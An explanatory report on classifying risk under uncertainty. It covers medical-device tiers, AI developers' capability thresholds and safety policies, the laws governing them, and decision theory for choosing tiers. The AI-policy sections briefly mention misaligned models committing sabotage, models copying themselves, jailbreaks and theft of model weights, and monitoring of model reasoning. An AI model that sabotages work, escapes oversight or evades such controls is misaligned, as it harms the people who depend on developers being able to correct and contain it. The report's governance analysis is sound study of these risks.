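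These figures would be less impressive for a diagnostic tool. Suppose one scan in ten shows a blockage. Among 1,000 scans, the software would detect about 88 of the 100 blockages and miss 12, and it would raise about 94 false alarms, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong. FDA considered this acceptable for a notification tool. A false alarm would take up a little of a specialist's time, and a patient whose blockage the software missed would get the same care as before. The agency concluded there were "no major risks" and did not require a study of how doctors read scans with the software's help, because the software offered no diagnosis.

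FDA's reasoning depends on radiologists reading scans that trigger no alert as promptly and carefully as they did before. Viz.ai's study used stored scans, so it could not test this. FDA did consider the risks that an alert for one patient would delay the reading of another's scan and that doctors would use the alerts as diagnoses. It classed both as minor and relied on testing and labelling to control them.

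The stated purpose therefore mattered more than the algorithm. The table shows the same basic software with four different purposes. The European entries are interpretations of Rule 11 and the grid, and a notified body could disagree with some of them.

| Stated purpose | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stores and sends scans without analysing them | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |
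| Alerts a specialist while a radiologist reads every scan | Class II, as triage software | Class IIb on the grid; arguably class III on the wording of Rule 11 |
| Scores the damage to help a doctor interpret the scan | Class II, as diagnostic software | Class IIb if it only assists the doctor; class III if treatment depends on its result |
| Diagnoses the stroke and decides which scans a radiologist need not read | Class III at first, unless the maker finds a suitable predicate | Class III |

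The two middle American cases share a class but require different evidence. The maker of an alerting tool has to show that the tool sorts cases effectively, for example by getting urgent scans in front of a specialist sooner. The maker of a diagnostic tool has to show that the tool makes doctors more accurate. So an outsider can't tell from the class alone how thoroughly the maker tested the software.

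The wording of the purpose can be very precise. Under the regulation FDA created for ContaCT, a triage program may not mark a location on the original image or remove a scan from the radiologist's queue. When FDA classified ContaCT, software that drew a doctor's attention to part of a mammogram was still in class III. FDA moved it to class II through an order published in the Federal Register in January 2020, on the same day as the triage regulation. The order also covered software for breast ultrasound and for finding lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays.

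European guidance assigns class III to software that analyses images to make treatment decisions in acute stroke. The regulators' forum gives much the same example for its highest category. A manufacturer that wants a lower class has a reason to describe its product as an alert, even if it expects busy doctors to act on it. American manufacturers have a similar incentive, because describing the product this way can let them avoid a study of doctors' accuracy. But they can't escape regulation by calling the output advice, because American law still counts software that analyses medical images as a device.

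Later makers have used the device type that ContaCT created. In March 2023, for example, FDA cleared through the 510(k) route Rapid NCCT Stroke, which looks for signs of stroke on scans taken without contrast dye. FDA assessed the change in the kind of scan by comparing the device with a predicate, so the maker didn't have to start again in class III.

### Planning for changes after clearance

AI developers often retrain their software on new data, which can make it better for some patients and worse for others. Ordinarily, a developer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review some future changes in advance. In the plan, the developer describes the planned changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. The developer can then release a version that meets the plan without another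 submission.

For example, a company that makes stroke software might plan to retrain its program for a new make of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it detects at least as many blockages as the current one on an independent set of scans. The company could not use this plan to turn an alerting tool into a diagnostic one, because that would change the intended use.

FDA authorised the first change control plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Congress did not give it explicit authority to do so until December 2022. In February 2023 FDA classified a program from Caption Health that estimates how well the heart pumps, and created a class II device type for imaging software with such a plan. It added the device type to the regulations in June 2026,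 in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026).

FDA identified two risks from the planned changes themselves. A new version may be less accurate at existing or added tasks, and doctors may misunderstand what has changed. The maker must therefore assess the risks of each planned change and document how the change will be tested. The labelling must include a version history and explain how users will learn about updates.

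Such a plan partly addresses the problem of systems that change after classification, because FDA considers a series of future versions instead of a single one. It also limits the chain of comparisons seen with morcellators, because by law another maker can use as a predicate only the version FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under the plan. But the plan covers only changes the maker foresaw. It may not help if hospitals start using the software for different patients or a supplier changes a component without warning.

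### Proposals in late 2026

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules. The proposal would relax the classification rules for certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament planned to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it becomes law. Until then, manufacturers must follow the existing rules, including Rule 11.

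In the United States, FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper with a risk grid much like the international one. One axis is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and the other is the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington points out that FDA has not explained how positions on the grid correspond to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence it would expect for each.

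FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the device closely afterwards. This could suit software whose errors are easy to record and quick to correct. It would be riskier for a device whose harm is hard to trace. Some hospitals, for example, failed to report injuries from morcellators.

FDA stresses on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. By November it had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for device guidance in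 the 2027 fiscal year.

Generative AI is hard to fit into either system because both depend on a stated purpose. MedTech Dive noted that a model's intended use is harder to define when it accepts open-ended questions and performs many tasks. A doctor could ask the same model to summarise a patient's record and then to say whether a scan shows a stroke. Many device makers will also build on a general model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. FDA says the device maker must evaluate the finished product, and it has asked how makers could detect and respond to such updates. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models for device makers to cite.

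## How AI developers set capability thresholds

A general AI model has no single stated purpose, so the largest AI developers sort models by what they can do. The UK government called this practice responsible capability scaling.

In September 2023, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first policy based on capability thresholds. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind had broadly similar policies by May 2024.

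### The if-then design

When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards.

To write such a commitment, a developer works out how the harm could happen and what prevents it now. For many weapons the main obstacle is expertise, so the developer might set a capability threshold at the point where a model can stand in for a missing expert. It then tests the model with exam questions and practice tasks, and sometimes with trials in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer needs the safeguards in place before release, and for some abilities before it develops the model further.

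Test results are often unclear, so it matters a lot who has the burden of proof. A developer could wait for evidence that a model has a dangerous ability before applying safeguards, or it could apply them unless it can show that the ability is absent, which is called a rule-out. With a rule-out, poor evidence leads to more protection, much as American law keeps a new type of medical device in class III until someone makes the case for a lower class. Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used similar reasoning, announcing that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model.

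The thresholds are guesses about where danger begins. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

### What becomes stricter

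At higher thresholds, developers first strengthen security, especially around the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND, an American research institute, grades weight security from SL1 to SL5. Anthropic thinks its upper thresholds would probably require something like SL4. RAND says SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

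Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with a model. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and bounties for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting round the restrictions). The safeguards can differ by customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model. Anybody can use Fable, but only vetted organisations and individuals get direct access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

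Internal controls cover the developer's own staff and the models working alongside them, because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. At its highest threshold, Anthropic recommends restrictions that even a chief executive could not easily evade. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes more secure research environments and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

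External review also increases, although only Anthropic among the three developers ties a full public review of its risk assessment to a particular threshold.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds, each with a plan for the company and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
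|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New chemical or biological weapons: a model replaces scarce specialists | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 |
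| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a model with sensitive access could plausibly commit sabotage | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor it | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research: AI replaces or dramatically speeds up top research teams | Keep and analyse full records of AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test alignment and get outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

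The wording for known weapons refers to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Testers still have to decide how much help is significant.

The sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do little harm in a chat window but much more if a company relied on it to write the code that trains its successor. An unchanged model can therefore cross this threshold when the company gives it more access.

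Anthropic has found the threshold for automated research the hardest to define. A company could cross it with a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, defined as doubling its pace. As an illustration, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

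Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough. Suppose the efficiency of methods and the amount of computing power each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. If doubling productivity doubled the pace at which methods improve, they would become nine times as efficient in a year, while computing power would still triple. The combined gain would be 9 × 3 = 27. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, progress would be only one and a half times as fast.

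To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be double the pace the company would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI made up the difference. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, after rewording the threshold in April. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing process in which each gain produces a larger one.

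Finally, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and continued progress must seem likely to bring more acceleration. Anthropic can count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on this allowance in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

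OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one that reaches Critical could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

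OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company was still using the Critical level on 1 September, when it placed a model there for the first time.

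Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of them is the ability to fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a roughly comparable cost. Its researchers also run early-warning tests, designed to raise an alert before a model reaches the critical level. The gap between the alert and the critical level should cover the progress a model might make before the next round of tests, and give the company time to prepare safeguards.

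The three companies set their thresholds for automated research at different levels, so crossing one company's threshold doesn't imply the same danger as crossing another's. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level is either an AI researcher better than any human or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose pace had tripled could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's Critical level, though it would probably have reached OpenAI's High level much earlier.

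### Who decides, and how sure they must be

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, only after deciding. The board and the trust must approve the assessment if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the danger its models add to that from other developers' models, being small.

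OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body decides whether a model's safety case is good enough for release. All three companies therefore judge their own products. IEC 61508 is stricter and requires assessors to be more independent where an accident could do more harm.

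None of the companies gives a numerical standard of proof. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument", and concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as one. Anthropic's standard also varies between thresholds. The sabotage threshold is met if a model could plausibly carry out sabotage. For automated research, Anthropic has to "determine" that the threshold is met, so doubt does not automatically lead to a stricter tier, as it would if Anthropic had to rule the capability out.

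OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements to support that standard. A blog post from the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because readers need to know which safeguards a company will build, how well they have to work, and how confident the company must be that they do.

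### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until 2026, each of Anthropic's tiers was an AI Safety Level (ASL) with its own required safeguards. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, expecting to fill them in when it knew more. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

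Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that structure. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It also dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future levels.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, Anthropic has to describe the danger that remains after its safeguards, whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, and whether the benefits justify the risk. The August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, makes its case on misaligned models in eight claims, one of which is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic also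 publishes a Roadmap of goals with dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal of matching its bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds were less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show the risk was high. A longer laboratory study also gave an ambiguous result, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it could not use such evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

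Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the protections it might need at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. In July 2026, Anthropic noted that this situation had not yet arisen.

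The main criticism is that Anthropic gave up its promise to stop just as the promise was becoming harder to keep. Its reasons are better for some of the changes than for others. Not listing safeguards years in advance makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. But if tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, that is a reason to act earlier, as Anthropic did under the old policy. The argument about competitors may be correct, but every developer in a race can make it, and none of them will stop if they all accept it.

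Anthropic has retained some conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay, if necessary, to match competitors that can all make such an argument. These conditions will seldom be met when several companies are closely matched and keep their research secret. The company says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would seriously consider doing so.

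Outsiders can also find it hard to tell what would change the company's judgements about thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes these judgements as "a function of vibes" and asks what biology test result would have been high enough to trigger the next level. Mowshowitz also thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

External review partly addresses this. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and need the trust's approval. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed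 that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July.

### Capability, risk and computing power

A capability threshold says what a model could do, which is only part of the risk. A risk threshold also takes account of how often people would try to misuse the model and how well the safeguards work. Suppose that ten groups a year try to build a weapon, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. If safeguards stop nine out of ten groups from getting that help, the expected number of extra attacks is

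10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year,

or one every 50 years. With 100 groups it would be one every five years. With ten groups and safeguards that worked only half the time, it would be one every ten years. The model's ability is the same in all three cases.

Risk is what people care about, and safety engineers use it to choose a SIL. But for AI nobody has good data on the number of attempts at misuse, and a company that wanted a lower tier could choose an optimistic figure. Capability is easier to test. Basing the tier on capability also means that, as with aviation's levels, an unknown likelihood cannot lower it. But capability thresholds don't account for changes in the world. A model that was safe to release when few people wanted to misuse it could become dangerous if many more did. Anthropic's Risk Reports move towards judging risk, although the company describes the result in words such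 as "low" or "very low" and has no tolerable frequency to compare it with.

Developers can also sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. They can estimate this before there is a model to test, and an outsider can check it fairly easily. But it is a crude guide to danger and becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with fewer than 4 × 10²⁴. A fixed limit would then miss new models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Training compute also leaves out improvements made after training, such as better tools. It works best for deciding which models need a closer look.

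### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though its developer can argue that it does not. The developer can show that it meets its duties under the Act by following the safety chapter of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine any developer that breaches those duties.

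Developers who follow the code must write a safety framework and define their own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although developers can add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must say in advance when it would consider a risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for weak tests and later improvements, and hold back a model whose risks are not acceptable. This goes further than a capability threshold because the developer has to judge the remaining risk as well as the model's abilities.

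California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and use outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify where to set the thresholds or which safeguards to attach to them. A company must follow its published framework but can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a rewrite like Anthropic's would be legal.

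Amendments brought the requirements of New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, close to those of California's law. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy is not meant to cover every legal duty. A promise it makes only in the voluntary policy may therefore not be enforceable under these laws. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, but the new document also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among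 the three areas the Preparedness Framework tracks.

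## What theory says about choosing a tier under uncertainty

Engineers, device makers and AI developers often have to choose a tier when they are unsure which one is right. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the choice depends on how likely each tier is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The basic rule

Suppose there are two tiers. Overclassifying a system costs *C*, mostly in unnecessary tests and delay. Underclassifying it costs *U*, the harm that the higher tier would have prevented. Let *p* be the probability that the system belongs in the higher tier. Assessors who choose the lower tier face an expected loss of *pU*, and those who choose the higher tier face an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. The higher tier is therefore better when *pU* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

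*p* > *C* / (*C* + *U*).

If underclassification is 50 times as bad as overclassification, so that *C* = 1 and *U* = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The assessors should then choose the higher tier even if they are 97% sure that the lower one is right. Picking the more likely tier is the right rule only if the two mistakes are equally bad, which makes the threshold 50%.

Philosophers of science have a related idea called the argument from inductive risk. As Steel explains it in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, how much evidence people need before they accept a hypothesis can depend on how serious a mistake would be. Critics object that this treats accepting a hypothesis as an action. Whatever its merits in science, the objection has little force here, because putting a system in a tier is an action.

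### Relaxing the assumptions

The rule assumes two tiers, known costs, a higher tier that prevents the harm, and a decision that must be made now. Real cases usually break at least one of these assumptions.

With more than two tiers, assessors can work out the expected loss for each and choose the smallest. Say a system has a 60% chance of belonging in the lowest of three tiers, 30% in the middle one and 10% in the highest. Overclassification costs 1 for each tier of error. Underclassification costs 10 for an error of one tier and 100 for an error of two. The expected losses are then:

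- lowest tier: 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 13
- middle tier: 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6
- highest tier: 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5

The highest tier is the best choice, although it is the least likely to match the actual risk. It is only slightly better than the second-highest, so the choice between them matters little, but the lowest tier is clearly a bad choice.

If *C* and *U* are uncertain, the assessors should use their averages, and a small chance of a very large harm can account for most of the average. Suppose *C* is 1, and *U* has a 90% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 1,000. The more likely value of *U* gives a threshold of 9%. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109, which gives a threshold of 0.9%.

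A company bears most of the cost of unnecessary tests, while patients or the public bear most of the harm from a missed danger. If *U* is 50 but the company would bear only a tenth of it, the company's own threshold is 1/6, or 17%, instead of 2%. An honest company that considered only its own losses would therefore put systems in the lower tier that society would want in the higher one. This is a reason for outsiders to check how manufacturers and AI developers classify their own systems.

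The threshold also rises if the higher tier would prevent only some of the harm. If it would prevent a tenth of it, the threshold is again 17%, because only a tenth of *U* depends on the choice of tier. This applies to the morcellator, since a clinical trial might well have missed the hidden cancers.

### Testing or waiting before deciding

A test is useful for choosing a tier only if some result would change the choice. If a system has a 10% chance of belonging in the higher tier, again with *C* = 1 and *U* = 50, assessors without a test would choose the higher tier and face an expected loss of 0.9. A perfect test would eliminate that loss, so it would be worth up to 0.9 to them.

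Now suppose the test flags 90% of the systems that belong in the higher tier and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't. If the system passes, the chance that it belongs in the higher tier falls to 1.4%, below the 2% threshold, so the assessors can choose the lower tier. Averaged over both test results, their expected loss falls to 0.68, and the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.22.

If the test flags only 80% of the dangerous systems, a system that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. The assessors should then choose the higher tier whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision. If they instead moved every system that passed into the lower tier, their expected loss would rise from 0.9 without the test to 1.18.

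The threshold can also change if assessors can revise their decision later. If they can start a system in the higher tier and move it down once they have better evidence, overclassifying it does less damage. If this lowers *C* from 1 to 0.2, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.4%. This is an argument for rules like the one that automatically places new medical devices in class III. Starting in the lower tier is reasonable when people would notice the harm quickly and could undo it.

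### Why the most likely tier is the wrong guide

Assessors face a similar problem when they judge which safety integrity level (SIL) a finished safety function has reached. The serious mistake here is to rate the function too high, because a plant might then rely on protection it doesn't have.

Suppose an assessor's best guess at the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.003, in the middle of the SIL 2 band, but the assessor thinks the true figure is as likely to be ten times higher as ten times lower. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the PFD follows a bell curve, can represent this belief. If the median is 0.003 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1.6, there is about a two-thirds probability that the PFD is within a factor of five of the median.

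The assessor's confidence that the function meets SIL 2 or better is the probability that its PFD is below 0.01. In this distribution,

P(PFD < 0.01) = Φ(ln(0.01 / 0.003) / 1.6) ≈ 0.77,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The assessor is thus about 77% sure of SIL 2 or better, and SIL 2 is by far the most likely single level, at 53%. But the mean PFD is

0.003 × e^(1.6² / 2) ≈ 0.011,

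which is in the SIL 1 band.

The mean is the right figure for the plant because it is the probability, given the assessor's beliefs, that the function will fail the next time it is needed. It is much higher than the median because a function ten times worse than the median has a PFD 0.027 higher, while one ten times better has a PFD only 0.0027 lower. About four-fifths of the mean comes from the 23% chance that the function falls short of SIL 2.

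Bloomfield and colleagues developed this argument for dependability cases, which are structured arguments that a system is reliable enough. They fixed the peak of the distribution instead of its median. With the peak at 0.003, the mean moved into the SIL 1 band once confidence in SIL 2 fell below about 67%.

The researchers also asked 12 safety experts to judge a real design. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident of SIL 2 or better, yet their judgements implied a PFD of 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. The experiment was small and covered one system, and they used it mainly to show that lopsided beliefs are plausible. If an assessor's uncertainty were symmetrical, the mean and the median would be the same.

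Under uncertainty, safety assessors already follow a rule of thumb of claiming safety integrity level (SIL) 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. Bloomfield and colleagues think the calculation supports this rule. They suggest reducing the claim by at least two levels if the case rests mainly on the developers having followed a recommended process.

Testing can help by making the worst possibilities less likely. In the lognormal example, 300 demands without a failure would reduce the mean PFD from 0.011 to about 0.0016, well inside SIL 2. Before testing, the assessor should give the function only about a 42% chance of doing this, so the result would be informative.

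Experts may be unwilling to describe a whole distribution and say only that they believe the PFD is below *y*, with doubt *x*. At worst, the function always fails if they are wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand is at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, experts who believe that the PFD is below 1 in 10,000 would have to be 99.91% sure of it. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe experts who claimed the even greater confidence that stricter targets require.

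### How risk matrices can rank the smaller risk higher

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, which assigns a priority such as low, medium or high to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. Cox's (2008) mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that these matrices can give the smaller of two risks a higher priority.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The first leak is rated medium because the severity of each spill is negligible, while the second is rated high. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The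 error arises because the top frequency category covers both an event that happens 840 times a week and one that happens once.

More careful design can reduce such errors but not remove them. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, points of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, but the cells have horizontal and vertical edges. Some cells must therefore contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Cox's minimum standard is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post that works through the proof, shows that a matrix that meets this standard needs at least three priority levels, because a top-priority cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-priority one.

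Cox added two more conditions. A small change in a risk should not move it from the lowest priority to the highest, and equal risks should get equal ratings as far as the grid allows. A three-by-three matrix with three priority levels can then have only one pattern. Every cell in the lowest likelihood or lowest severity category is low priority, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is high, and the other three are medium.

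This pattern can underrate rare catastrophes. If each axis runs from 0 to 1 in three equal steps, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.3 and a severity of 1 has a risk of 0.3 but gets a low rating, while a hazard with a likelihood and severity of 0.4 each has a risk of only 0.16 but gets a medium rating.

Risk matrices do worst when the more severe hazards are less likely. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and that a two-by-two matrix divides both at 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 has a risk of 0.09 and is rated medium. A hazard with 0.375 on both has a risk of about 0.14 and is rated low. Every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so choosing at random would be better than using the matrix.

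Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 blood infections. The more severe infections were rarer. With the real data, the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category, and the researchers got a reversal only by adding hypothetical infections that fitted the same trend. But the low category was so broad that the largest risk in it was about a thousand times the smallest. They concluded that people can keep using matrices to inform decisions but should not decide by the matrix alone.

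This conclusion seems fair for ordinary, familiar hazards. It is less reassuring when choosing a tier for something new, where the main concern is often a severe harm that assessors think unlikely.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that figure on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a mistake in the argument may be far larger than one in a billion. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

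P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The report estimates only P(*X* | *A*). If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's example, in which 1% of doubt accounted for nearly all of the risk, has the same form.

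It is not pessimistic to assume that 1 in 1,000 arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can come from the theory, the model or the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory well and knew that the stakes were high, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The yield was 15 megatons, compared with the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

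Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in the United States, could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and people can only observe a planet that has survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had run for five years.

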